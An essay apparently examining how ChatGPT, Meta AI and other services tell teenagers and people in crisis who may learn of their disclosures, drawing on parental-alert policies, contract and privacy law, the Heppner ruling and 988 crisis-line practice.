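For *Growing Up Digital* (2017), the Children's Commissioner for England gave teenagers Instagram's terms of use, which were then more than 5,000 words long and filled 17 pages. The teenagers struggled with the text or gave up on it. Jenny Afia, a privacy lawyer, rewrote the terms on a single page, and the teenagers then understood enough to object to some of what they had accepted. The demonstration involved a small group and did not compare scores, but it suggests that the original terms were hard to understand partly because of how they were written.

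*Children's data and privacy online* (2019), a larger project at the London School of Economics, helps to explain what young people miss. Sonia Livingstone, Mariya Stoilova and Rishita Nandagiri held workshops with 169 UK children aged 11 to 16. The children had thought a good deal about what to keep from parents, teachers and friends, but they knew much less about what companies do with data. They tended to think of data as what they had knowingly handed over, which leaves out what companies infer from it.

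Parental alerts connect these two kinds of privacy, because a company infers from a teenager's messages that they may be in danger and then tells their mother. A 14-year-old who deletes texts and locks a diary to keep things from their mother may not think that she could also find out through the company.

Most general chatbots set a minimum age of 13 or higher, but younger children still use them. In a 2019 study, Jun Zhao and colleagues talked to 29 UK children aged 6 to 10. The children could recognise risks such as strangers asking for personal details, but they struggled with the idea that an app might track them. None of these researchers tested a notice about escalation, so the best wording for a 10-year-old or a 15-year-old is still a matter of judgement.

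### When the person alerted is a parent

An adult who turns on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can choose who is alerted, such as a sister, colleague or friend, but alerts about a teenager with a linked account go only to a parent or guardian. That may be the right person, because parents are often home at night, can sit with the child and arrange treatment, and usually know things about the child that no company could learn from a chat.

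But the child may also be talking about the parent. A teenager who writes about wanting to die may be living with a father who hits them, or with parents who would throw them out for being gay. Perhaps more commonly, the parents mean well but respond badly, for example by shouting or confiscating the phone the child uses to talk to friends.

Twelve clinicians helped Mock and colleagues write test conversations and safety criteria for chatbots used by 13- to 17-year-olds. The criteria account for the fact that the adults in a teenager's life may be unsafe or unavailable, so a chatbot does not meet the criteria if it tells every unhappy teenager to talk to a parent. The researchers also cite earlier work in which adolescents often feared that if they told a provider something, the provider would notify their parents.

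A notice for a minor therefore needs more detail than one for an adult. It should name the parent who would get the alert and state whether that parent would see the messages themselves, a summary or just a warning. The teenager also needs to know whether they will be told about the alert before the parent gets it, and where they can get help if that parent isn't safe. OpenAI and Meta have each published enough about their systems to show how much of this a teenager could find out.

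### OpenAI's linked teen accounts

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Its help page for parents and teenagers, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, describes the current procedure. Either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation, and the other must accept it before their accounts are linked. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so if parents have separated, only one of them would receive an alert from OpenAI.

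Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. Software looks for prompts that indicate a serious concern about self-harm. A small team of specially trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress, and if they find any, OpenAI notifies the parent by text message, email or push notification. The notification covers what the system detected, support resources and a way to contact OpenAI. The company also notifies the parent if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

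Parents can't read the conversations, and OpenAI promises to share only what parents need to support the teenager's safety. In the one sentence of the help page addressed to teenagers, OpenAI explains that linking accounts lets a parent manage certain settings and "receive safety notifications in limited situations". The sentence doesn't mention suicide or self-harm, or that a human reviewer may read the chat before a parent is notified. Teenagers have to read further to find those details.

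Human review takes time. According to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a press report from the launch, alerts arrived within hours of the system flagging a conversation, and OpenAI was working to shorten the delay. This account is second-hand and a year old, so the system may have changed. If there is still a delay, the teenager may have closed the app by the time a parent checks on them.

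Neither the help page nor the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), describes a message to the teenager before, when or after OpenAI sends an alert. Both describe in some detail what the parent receives, and the help page lists other events that the account holder hears about, such as the end of parental controls at 18. OpenAI therefore probably sends the teenager no such message, although it has not said so outright. As far as the published procedure goes, a teenager learns about a particular alert from the parent.

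Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. This is a reasonable safeguard against a child quietly switching off the alerts before a crisis. But a 15-year-old who wants to talk about her stepfather can't unlink her account from his without OpenAI telling him. She could instead leave out the important part or use a different service. Neither page explains whether unlinking stops an alert that is already with the reviewers.

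In the launch post, OpenAI also said it might contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. The company was still working out the process at the time. A full notice would have to cover emergency services too, since a teenager who is content for a parent to be told may feel differently about the police.

### Meta AI's parent alerts

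In February 2026, Meta announced that it would alert parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searched there for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time (*New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support*, 2026). Meta told both the parents and the teenagers that the alerts were coming, and did so again in May before extending them to the European Union, Brazil and India.

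In April, Meta began showing supervising parents the subjects their teenager had raised with its chatbot, Meta AI, over the previous seven days. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), one of the subjects is "Health and Wellbeing", and a parent who taps on it can see categories such as mental health. The subject appears even if the chatbot declined to answer. Parents don't see the messages or the replies, and teenagers can see the same list of subjects, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

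A subject can appear on that list even when there is no danger. A 14-year-old who asks what a panic attack feels like reveals something to a supervising parent, even though her question is nowhere near the threshold for an alert. If a notice told her only that her parents would hear about "serious risk", she would underestimate how much they could already see.

The alerts for chats followed on 16 July 2026, for parents using Instagram supervision in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. A dedicated AI system looks for conversations in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. A person then reviews every chat the system flags. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent anyway, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary.

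The Next Web's *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with its AI* (2026) reports that the parent receives a notification with expert advice on how to raise the subject, but not the teenager's exact message. Withholding the message protects some of the teenager's privacy, but it also leaves the parent to ask what happened, and a teenager who had no warning of the alert may be unprepared for the question.

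Meta's threshold appears to be lower than OpenAI's, whose reviewers look for signs of acute distress. Neither company has published its detailed criteria, so the two might still treat the same chat alike. The wording of a notice should reflect how the company handles ambiguous cases. "We'll tell your parent if you are in danger" would be inaccurate at Meta, because a dark joke or a song lyric might be enough to trigger an alert.

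According to the July announcement, when a teenager seems to be thinking about suicide, the chatbot directs them to crisis helplines and encourages them to contact a parent or another trusted adult. The announcement mentions no message telling the teenager that an alert is on its way. Social Media Today reported that teen users would "also be notified about this update", which would match the advance notice Meta gave for search alerts. Like an onboarding notice, a message about a new feature can arrive long before a crisis. A teenager who joined supervision in September would have missed the message unless Meta repeats it when accounts are set up.

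Teenagers can check for themselves what their parents can see. An older Instagram help page describes a "View what they can see" option for supervised teenagers, and the Instagram page of Meta's Family Center lists what supervising parents can see and be told. In September 2026, however, that list included the search alerts and the chat subjects but not the July alerts for chats, so even a careful teenager who checked it would have got an incomplete answer.

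According to a 2024 Instagram help page, a parent and teenager must both agree to supervision, and either can end it. Meta tells families that the parent learns immediately if the teenager ends it, so the teenager faces the same difficulty as a ChatGPT user with a linked account.

Meta is also building a system to contact emergency services when a chat with Meta AI suggests that someone of any age is at imminent risk of suicide. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made over 19,000 such referrals in the year before the announcement. Once the system is in use for chats, a notice that mentions only parents will be out of date.

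### When the service gets the age wrong

All of this depends on the company knowing that the user is under 18. Many children give a false birth date to open an account early. According to Wait Until 8th's *A Parent's Guide to the Supervision Feature*, such a child may later appear to be an adult on Instagram, and the parent can't supervise the account until someone corrects the date.

OpenAI also estimates age with software. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accepts users aged 13 and over, requires parental consent for those under 18, and applies a teen experience to accounts whose users its model predicts are under 18. When OpenAI announced its plan to predict age, it said it would use teen settings if it was unsure of a user's age.

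If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, any notice she sees will be the adult one, which describes Trusted Contact and doesn't mention parents. If nobody had linked her account, no parent would have received an alert anyway, but she gets an offer meant for adults and less protection in the conversation. If her mother had linked the account, OpenAI removes the parental controls, stops the safety notifications and informs them both. The daughter can correct the mistake through age verification, but her mother has to notice the message and invite her again, and the daughter has to accept. Until then, the mother may wrongly believe that she would receive an alert.

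The opposite error, classifying an adult as under 18, is less serious for confidentiality. A 30-year-old may read about parental alerts that could never be sent, because alerts go only to a linked account, and he might hold back for fear of one. Even when the software predicts a teenager's age correctly, no alerts go to a parent unless someone has linked their accounts. The notice has to reflect whether that link exists, because a notice based on age alone would be wrong for many users.

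Anthropic, by contrast, restricts its chatbot Claude to adults and disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor, ABC News reports. Ending a minor's access avoids showing them the wrong notice, but it gives a 16-year-old in distress a reason to hide their age, which is one of the facts a chatbot most needs to respond well.

Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots to measure how much difference knowing a user's age can make. They tested the chatbots with and without an instruction that gave the teenager's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria without the instruction and 24.9% with it. Most of the improvement was in areas other than the emergencies relevant to a confidentiality notice. Even with the instruction, chatbots failed to respond properly 52%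 of the time when conversations included indirect signs of suicide risk, and about 75% of the time when they included self-harm.

A language model played the teenager and another scored the replies, so the percentages are estimates from a simulation. The researchers also tested the models through developer interfaces, without the separate monitoring that OpenAI and Meta describe. Even so, a company could not safely rely on the chatbot alone to notice when a teenager has begun to confide in it and then explain who might find out.

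### Rules written for minors

European data protection law comes closest to requiring a notice that a child can follow. The reason is that children may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, according to Recital 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation. Recital 58 calls for clear and plain language that a child can easily understand, and Article 12 makes this a duty. A notice addressed to children would therefore fall short if only an adult could follow it, even if it were accurate.

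Under the GDPR, a child under 16 (or as low as 13 if a country chooses) needs parental authorisation before an online service can rely on the child's consent to process data. Recital 38 makes an exception for preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child, evidently because some children would not seek help if they had to ask a parent first. The exception covers permission to use the service and doesn't forbid the service to contact a parent later.

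The UK's Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office issued under the Data Protection Act 2018, asks online services that children are likely to use for concise, prominent privacy information suited to the child's age. It also asks for "bite-sized" explanations at the point where a particular use of data begins. For a parental alert, that point is arguably when the system flags a conversation and sends it to a reviewer. A long document that a teenager accepted months earlier would not meet this standard.

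Under the Code's standard on parental controls, a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity should give the child an obvious sign while the monitoring is happening. Meta's weekly list of subjects looks like monitoring. OpenAI says its controls provide no real-time monitoring, and an occasional alert is harder to classify, but the reason for the standard applies to alerts as well as to the weekly list. The Code leaves a gap because it does not cover preventive or counselling services. A chatbot that actually offered counselling might therefore fall outside it, while a general chatbot or wellbeing app would be covered.

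The United States has no federal equivalent for teenagers. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. A company whose service is directed at these children, or that knows a user is under 13, must notify the parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting most personal information. Parents may also ask to review what the company has collected. Because COPPA requires notice to the parents, a notice that complies can still leave the child uninformed. The law stops applying at 13, the age at which most of these chatbots begin to admit users.

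Health care law, by contrast, lets some minors decide for themselves. In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they have enough understanding and intelligence to fully grasp what it involves. Clinicians in England and Wales assess this ability, known as Gillick competence, for each decision, much as they assess capacity in adults. They generally keep a competent child's confidences, encourage the child to involve a parent, and disclose without the child's agreement when there is a risk of serious harm.

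Every US state has its own laws on when minors can consent to care. In California, people aged 12 and over can consent to outpatient mental-health counselling if the professional judges them mature enough. The professional must normally involve a parent, but may decide against it after talking to the young person. Illinois also sets the minimum age at 12, but limits how many sessions a minor can have before a parent has to agree.

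These rules bind clinicians, and neither OpenAI nor Meta claims to be treating anyone. But under California's law, the professional asks the young person about the parent before contacting the parent. Neither company's published procedures include this step. OpenAI's reviewers check for acute distress and Meta's check the teenager's intent, but neither company describes checking whether home is safe. Whether a minor can cancel the contract behind an account is a separate legal question, and a teenager would not learn from the answer who receives the alert.

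### The dispute over telling parents

Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, pressed Meta to adopt its alerts to parents. In ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026), he accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but holds that parents need to know if their child may be at risk of self-harm. Unlike a chatbot, a parent can be with the child in person, but a parent who finds out too late can't help. OpenAI gave a similar reason for tolerating false alarms, arguing that it is better to alert a parent "so they can step in than to stay silent".

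That argument assumes that the parent is safe, notices the alert and knows what to do next. John Ackerman, a clinical expert quoted by The Next Web, thought such alerts could become "lip service" unless they were easy to use and led to real action. Neither company has published evidence on what happens in families after an alert. In the campaign group Fairplay's *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), its lawyer Brendan Bouffard objected on other grounds, arguing that a company serious about reducing suicide risk would stop designing chatbots to encourage compulsive use and emotional attachment. He may well be right about the design, but suicidal teenagers would still need someone to respond.

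One argument for privacy is that some teenagers will say less, or nothing, if they expect a parent to find out. The chatbot then doesn't detect the danger, and the parent doesn't hear of it. This argument has some support from a randomised trial in which adolescents were more willing to disclose when doctors assured them of confidentiality. A 16-year-old who understands a warning about as well as an adult also has a claim, as part of growing up, to decide who hears about their inner life, and *Gillick* recognises a version of that claim even below 16.

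Supporters of alerts can reply that privacy has never been absolute for minors or adults. Childline, the UK helpline for children, keeps what callers say confidential except in cases of serious danger. They can add that a teenager's claim to privacy is weakest when the teenager may not live to benefit from it. This argument is strong for a stated plan to attempt suicide, weaker for the ambiguous remarks that Meta passes on, and very weak when a parent is shown the words "mental health" because a teenager asked about panic attacks.

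People on either side of this dispute can agree that the teenager should know about the alert. The one serious objection is that a young person who hears that a parent is about to find out might run away or act before help arrives. In a few cases, that danger may justify waiting to tell the teenager until the parent is there, but it doesn't justify withholding the general rule in advance. Where the parent is the threat, the warning may give the teenager time to reach a different adult.

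## When the law treats a person as having been told

Companies put much of what they disclose about alerts in terms and policies that users accept at sign-up. US courts often hold users to those documents whether or not they have read them. Users who have read the terms have actual notice, while those who have not may still have inquiry notice, meaning the screen gave a reasonable person enough reason to look. Courts use inquiry notice to decide whether it is fair to enforce a contract, not to measure what anyone understood.

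Many of the recent cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Companies tend to rely on these clauses when a customer sues. The click that accepts an arbitration clause usually also accepts the rest of the terms, and often a privacy policy that mentions reviewers or the police.

### What makes a sign-up screen binding

Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), a law firm's review of recent decisions, places online agreements on a spectrum. With clickwrap, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts often enforce the terms. With browsewrap, the terms sit behind a link on the site and the company treats mere use as acceptance; these terms are harder to enforce. Many sign-up screens fall in between and use what lawyers call a sign-in wrap, in which a line near the button states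 that pressing it means accepting the linked terms, and the user presses it to get into the product.

Under California's test for a sign-in wrap, the screen must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows assent. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this test to a question-and-chat website in *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025).

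JustAnswer connects people with experts. Customers typed a question and then reached a payment page, where they paid $1 to $5 for an answer. Under the terms, that payment also enrolled them in a subscription costing $46 to $60 a month. Several customers sued, and JustAnswer asked the court to send their claims to arbitration.

The customers had signed up at different times and seen different pages. On Tasha Davis's page, the notice was in small grey text on a grey background, some distance from the button. Another customer saw a later version with a better colour, but the text was still small and badly placed. The court held that neither page gave reasonably conspicuous notice.

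Three other customers saw a box that JustAnswer had already ticked, beside a sentence beginning "I agree", and a button marked "Connect now". Nothing on the page explained that pressing the button meant accepting the terms, so the court did not need to decide whether the notice was visible enough. The court noted that the result might have been different if the customers had ticked the box themselves.

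In *Godun*, the company could not rely on messages that customers saw after signing up. Some customers received a text message with a link to the terms, and a line under the chat window's text box stated that a disclaimer covered the conversation. The court found that these messages came too late to be part of the sign-up and did not look like contracts. A chatbot company might well put a confidentiality notice in the same spot under the text box. After *Godun*, that notice would probably do little to create a contract, but it could still inform the person typing.

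Nelson also wrote separately to criticise a rule he had just applied. In his view, ordinary contract law lets a court infer assent from the context, without a sentence beginning "By clicking". The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has accepted a notice that began "I agree", so the same screen might bind users in some parts of the country but not others.

A chatbot company can meet even the stricter rule without much trouble. It needs a readable line beside the button, a visible link, and wording that matches the button. ClassPass lost *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (9th Cir. 2025) partly because its notice referred to "signing up" while the button read "Continue". A company that avoids such mistakes can bind a user who never opens the link.

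### The reasonable user

Judges ask what a "reasonably prudent Internet user", presumably someone sober and calm, would have noticed, and they can disagree about the answer. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit considered a video service that had put a small grey link to its terms beneath two large red subscription buttons. Judge Kidd, writing for the majority, held that the link did not give the subscriber inquiry notice. Judge Branch, dissenting, thought a reasonably prudent person would not have missed it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, remarked that neither opinion had any empirical support for its view of what a reasonable consumer would think.

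The *Tejon* majority also noted that the text by the buttons did not mention arbitration, although Zeus could easily have added it. The test did not require any particular design feature, so a company could still meet it without naming the clause it later relies on. If the terms include a passage about contacting the police, a line accepting "our Terms" may have the same legal effect as one that mentions the police.

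A misleading label can make a notice ineffective. In *Schlueter-Beckner v. SimpliSafe, Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 31 August 2026, a home-security company had called its terms "SimpliSafe Terms and Consent to Communicate, for Notifications and Alerts". The court held that a reasonable consumer would think these terms were only about communications. On another page, the company had printed a warning about saved credit-card details in navy italics, directly above a smaller grey line about its terms. The court compared the two and concluded that the company had made sure users saw only the warning. The decision is not precedent, but a court could easily make the same comparison for a chatbot whose sign-up screen advertises its voices in large type and mentions human reviewers in small print.

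Courts expect users to be more vigilant when they begin a continuing relationship, for instance by creating an account or downloading an app. A person who installs a chatbot in the middle of a crisis is beginning such a relationship. The crisis does not change the test for inquiry notice, so the person would have to rely on separate rules about capacity.

### Users under 18 can cancel

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, sets out those rules. Under section 14, a person under 18 can generally make only voidable contracts, which stand unless the minor cancels, or "disaffirms", them. The minor doesn't have to show that the notice was hard to see or that they misunderstood it.

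California's Family Code also lets minors disaffirm a contract, and they don't need any particular words to do it. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Refuses Video Game Company's Arbitration Bid in Minor-Involved Case* describes a 2024 appeal in which a young player got out of Electronic Arts' terms. He had expressly disaffirmed them and had stopped using the service shortly after suing.

In *Garcia v. Roblox*, the federal court for the Central District of California (2026) reached the opposite result. A girl who had used the gaming platform since she was about nine or ten sued with her parents but kept logging in afterwards. The court held that she could not keep the benefits of the contract while rejecting its obligations. It added that her parents had accepted the terms and supervised her use, which made it fair to hold her to the arbitration clause too. On this reasoning, a teenager who sues a chatbot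 company but still depends on the chatbot for support may have to stop using it to escape the terms.

Parents do not share the child's power to cancel. Spiro and Harwood (2025), in *Allowing Minors to Repudiate Their Agreements to Arbitrate*, discuss a New York case in which two pupils got out of their school's enrolment contracts while their mother remained bound. An appeal was pending when they wrote. The wording of a minor's refusal can also matter. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025), one minor's letter disaffirmed "all contracts", and the court treated it as an attack on the terms as a whole. A judge could have ruled on the provision that sent such questions to an arbitrator only if the minor had rejected that provision specifically, which few 15-year-olds would know to do without a lawyer.

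In March 2025, parents suing over harm to minors argued that an arbitration clause "buried" in Character.AI's terms could not bind children, as MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reported. In a Texas suit against the company behind the app, an arbitrator found that one minor's claims fell outside the clause, and a magistrate judge then let them go ahead in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The arbitrator's finding concerned what the clause covered and did not settle whether the child's click was binding.

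Cancelling a contract doesn't take back information that has already been shared. If a girl disaffirms a chatbot's terms a week after her father received an alert, he still knows what it said. A minor's power to cancel also depends on age alone, so a 17-year-old who understood every line may cancel, while a confused 19-year-old usually has to prove something more.

### Intoxicated adults and "reason to know"

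Under section 16 of the *Restatement*, an intoxicated adult can cancel a contract only if intoxication left them unable to understand the transaction, or to act reasonably in it, and the other party had reason to know this. RVCC's *Persons who are Intoxicated*, a textbook chapter, adds that someone who cancels after sobering up has to give back what they received, unless they used it up while drunk.

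A separate defence for mental illness may help some people in acute distress. CALI's *Incapacity Defenses*, a teaching text for law students, notes that it can cover temporary conditions. People who could not reasonably understand the transaction may use the defence even if the other party had no reason to know of their condition. Those who understood the transaction but could not act reasonably must show that the other party had reason to know of their condition. In either case the cause must be a mental illness or defect, so grief or panic after a break-up may not qualify.

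Under the *Restatement*, a party has "reason to know" a fact if it has information from which a person of ordinary intelligence would infer it. This differs from "should know", which implies a duty to find out. For example, a car dealer doesn't have to test customers for alcohol, but can't ignore obvious signs that a customer is drunk, such as being unable to stand.

For a chatbot, it matters a great deal when the user agreed, because the company's knowledge is judged at that moment. A new user on an ordinary sign-up screen has typed little more than an email address, so the company could fairly say it had no information about the user's condition, even if the first message five seconds later was "I'm drunk".

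Some products reverse this order. JustAnswer's customers typed their question before they reached the payment page. If a chatbot lets a guest describe how much they have drunk and then asks them to create an account, the company has that information before the click. The same can happen when an existing user has to accept new terms in the middle of a conversation. Terms accepted this way can be binding. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, which Proskauer reviews, a Pennsylvania court held two users of a finance app to terms they had accepted by pressing "I agree" in 2025, although an earlier "Continue" screen had not bound them.

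The law is less clear on whether a company has reason to know something that only its software has processed. Contract law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, and software is not an employee. But a company that stores each message, scans it for signs of danger and acts on the result can hardly claim that it lacked the information. The user's argument would be even stronger if a human reviewer had read the conversation, but weak if the only signs were spelling mistakes and a late hour.

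The rule also gives companies an awkward incentive not to look for signs of intoxication. "Reason to know" carries no duty to investigate, so a company that never looks may find its contracts easier to defend than one that looks carefully.

A drunk user who overcomes all this may still be unable to cancel the contract. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a person who retained some understanding can cancel only if the other side caused the drunkenness, gave too little in return, or departed from the normal pattern of such deals. A free account on standard terms would seldom meet any of these conditions. Contract law therefore gives most drunk users little practical protection. At best it releases them from the terms, but they needed to know who might read the conversation.

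### Health rules that let the notice wait

Two federal health rules deal more directly with patients who arrive in no condition to read a notice. Under 45 CFR 164.520, part of the HIPAA privacy rule, health-care providers give patients a notice of privacy practices that describes, among other things, when the provider may disclose information without the patient's permission. A provider who treats the patient directly must supply the notice by the date of the first service. If that service is electronic, the notice must appear automatically when the patient first requests care.

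In an emergency, the provider may wait and give the notice as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. It also doesn't have to try to get the usual written acknowledgement of receipt.

42 CFR 2.22 requires substance-use treatment programmes to tell patients at admission that federal law protects the confidentiality of their treatment records, and to give them a written notice of the programme's privacy practices. If a patient lacks the capacity to understand their medical status on arrival, the programme must do this as soon as they attain that capacity. A patient who arrives heavily intoxicated should therefore hear about confidentiality once they are sober enough to understand, even if they were never in a medical emergency.

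Most consumer chatbots fall outside both rules. HIPAA covers health plans, clearing houses that process health data, providers who conduct certain transactions electronically, such as billing, and contractors that handle patient information for any of these. The substance-use rule covers federally assisted programmes that present themselves as offering diagnosis, treatment or referral for substance use disorders. A chatbot that a hospital provides to its patients may come under HIPAA, while a similar product from an app store usually does not.

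If a chatbot company postponed its notice as hospitals can in an emergency, the notice could arrive after the user had already disclosed something, or never arrive. Hospital staff can often return to the patient in the morning, and emergency treatment may not depend on what the patient confides, but a chatbot user discloses things from the first message and can close the app at any time. The emergency exceptions are a better argument for keeping the first notice short than for leaving it out, because one sentence on a screen delays help far less than a form at a hospital desk.

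### What chatbot laws require companies to disclose

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws specifically about chatbots that people use for therapy or companionship. Four of these laws show how legislators have approached disclosure.

| Law | Products covered | What users must learn | When, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 (2025) | Mental-health chatbots that use generative AI | The chatbot is AI and not a human | Before first access; at the start of a session if the user has been away for more than seven days; whenever the user asks |
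| California SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | The chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors must be told in any case | For known minors, a reminder of this and a suggestion to take a break, at least every three hours by default |
| New York's AI companion law (in force since November 2025) | AI companions | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day; at least every three hours in a long one |
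| Washington HB 2225 (2026) | AI companion chatbots | The chatbot is AI and not a human | At the start and at least every three hours; every hour for minors |

None of these four laws, as enacted, requires a company to explain the limits of its confidentiality. A chatbot could remind a user every three hours that it is a machine and never mention that a reviewer might read the conversation or that a parent might receive an alert. The reminders could mislead some users, who may feel freer to confide in a program because they assume no person is involved.

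Utah's law comes closest to the subject. It bars companies from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information and what they type, with exceptions such as sharing with a health-care provider when the user consents. This may protect users better than a warning would, but the law doesn't require companies to tell users, before they disclose anything, who could still receive the information.

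The California, New York and Washington laws also require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. California makes companies publish details of the protocol on their websites. A user who looked it up might learn how the company responds to suicidal messages, but someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to do that.

The reminders about AI appear on a timer or at the start of a session, regardless of what the user has just revealed, but the crisis referral depends on what the user writes. To comply, a company must already recognise some disclosures of suicidal thoughts and answer them with a set message. The laws require this message to direct the user to help, but they don't require it to mention who else may find out about the disclosure.

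### *United States v. Heppner*

A court can hold a privacy policy against a user even if nobody asks whether the user read it. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* on whether a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were privileged, which would bar prosecutors from inspecting them.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege protected the documents because he had given Claude information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them.

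Rakoff rejected the claim on three grounds. Claude is not a lawyer, which alone was enough to defeat it. The conversations were not confidential. Heppner had also not used Claude to get legal advice, although Rakoff thought this point was perhaps closer. Because no lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, the question was whether he intended to get legal advice from Claude itself, not whether he later shared the results with his lawyers. Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff also refused to protect the documents as lawyers' working material, because Heppner had created them on his own initiative.

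Rakoff based his finding on confidentiality partly on Anthropic's privacy policy from February 2025. Under that policy, the company collected what users typed and what Claude replied, used both for training, and reserved the right to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff wrote that users consent to the policy and that it "clearly puts Claude's users on notice". He did not describe the sign-up screen or discuss whether Heppner had opened the policy.

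In *Godun*, by contrast, the judges examined the colour and position of a single line of text before deciding whether customers had notice. The approaches differ because JustAnswer had to prove that a contract existed, whereas a person who claims privilege has to show that the communication was confidential. As a result, a company may be unable to enforce an arbitration clause because its link was too faint, yet a policy behind an equally faint link could help to defeat a user's claim that a conversation was private.

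*Heppner* is weak evidence about what people in crisis know or expect. The defendant was an adult with lawyers, planning a legal defence, and the opinion does not discuss distress, intoxication or age. No reviewer had escalated his conversations, and the government obtained the documents from his home, not from Anthropic. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call it flawed in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* and see it as a threat to the legal help people can get from AI. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that Rakoff did not consider users who opt out of training on their conversations, who might have a better claim to confidentiality.

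The opinion may still matter to someone who uses a chatbot in place of a therapist. The Supreme Court held in *Jaffee v. Redmond* that US law protects confidential communications with a licensed psychotherapist. Rakoff, quoting a law professor, wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", which he thought could not exist between a user and Claude. He was not ruling on therapy, but by the same reasoning, a person who had told only a chatbot about a suicide attempt could not claim the psychotherapist privilege. If that person later fought for custody of a child, the other parent's lawyer might ask for the conversation, and a notice that mentioned only emergency alerts would not have warned the person of that risk.

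## What crisis lines tell callers, and when

Crisis lines faced this problem decades before chatbots did. People phone, text or message them when suicidal or badly distressed. Nobody signs up in advance, and many people first make contact in the middle of a crisis, so staff have no earlier, calmer chance to explain the limits of confidentiality. They may not have a later chance either, because the caller may never contact them again. Any notice has to be given during the contact itself, when a long explanation delays help.

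The main national crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people reach by calling or texting 988 or through an online chat. More than 200 local centres respond to these calls, texts and chats. Vibrant Emotional Health, a non-profit, runs the network for the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the Lifeline has received 23.3 million contacts, including 15.8 million calls, since it adopted the three-digit number in July 2022.

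### The first minutes of a 988 contact

According to SAMHSA's *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, a caller first hears a recorded greeting, which mentions that the centre may monitor or record the call, and then a menu with options for veterans and Spanish speakers. Music plays until a counsellor answers, typically in under a minute. Texters receive automatic prompts and a few questions about what they need, while chat users fill in a short survey. The counsellor then introduces themselves and asks about the person's safety. SAMHSA's account of these steps mentions no warning that the counsellor might send the police or an ambulance.

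The 988 Lifeline puts its confidentiality warning in its *Terms of Service*. Under the August 2026 version, people agree to the terms by calling, texting or chatting, and the Lifeline promises to show them a link to the terms each time. A texter can tap the link, but a caller would have to open a browser while waiting for a counsellor.

The Lifeline's terms are fairly specific for those who read them. Near the top, it says that people may have no choice about further help if a counsellor finds an urgent threat to someone's physical safety. Further down, after a section on fees, it lists the situations in which it may give identifying details to the authorities without permission: imminent risk of physical harm, a suicide attempt or overdose in progress, symptoms that could be a medical emergency, abuse or neglect of a minor or an elderly person, and threats against the service. In the section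 on fees, it warns that the person may be billed for an ambulance or a hospital stay.

A separate page explains that by "confidential", the 988 Lifeline means that it restricts who can use or share callers' information and protects it with security measures. It doesn't promise anonymity. Callers don't have to give a name or location, but the counsellor can see a caller's phone number or a chat user's IP address, which identifies a device on the internet. SAMHSA says that in rare cases, a counsellor who fears an immediate risk to life asks a 911 dispatcher for help. The dispatcher may then get the phone or internet company to locate the device, so a caller who withholds their address may still be found.

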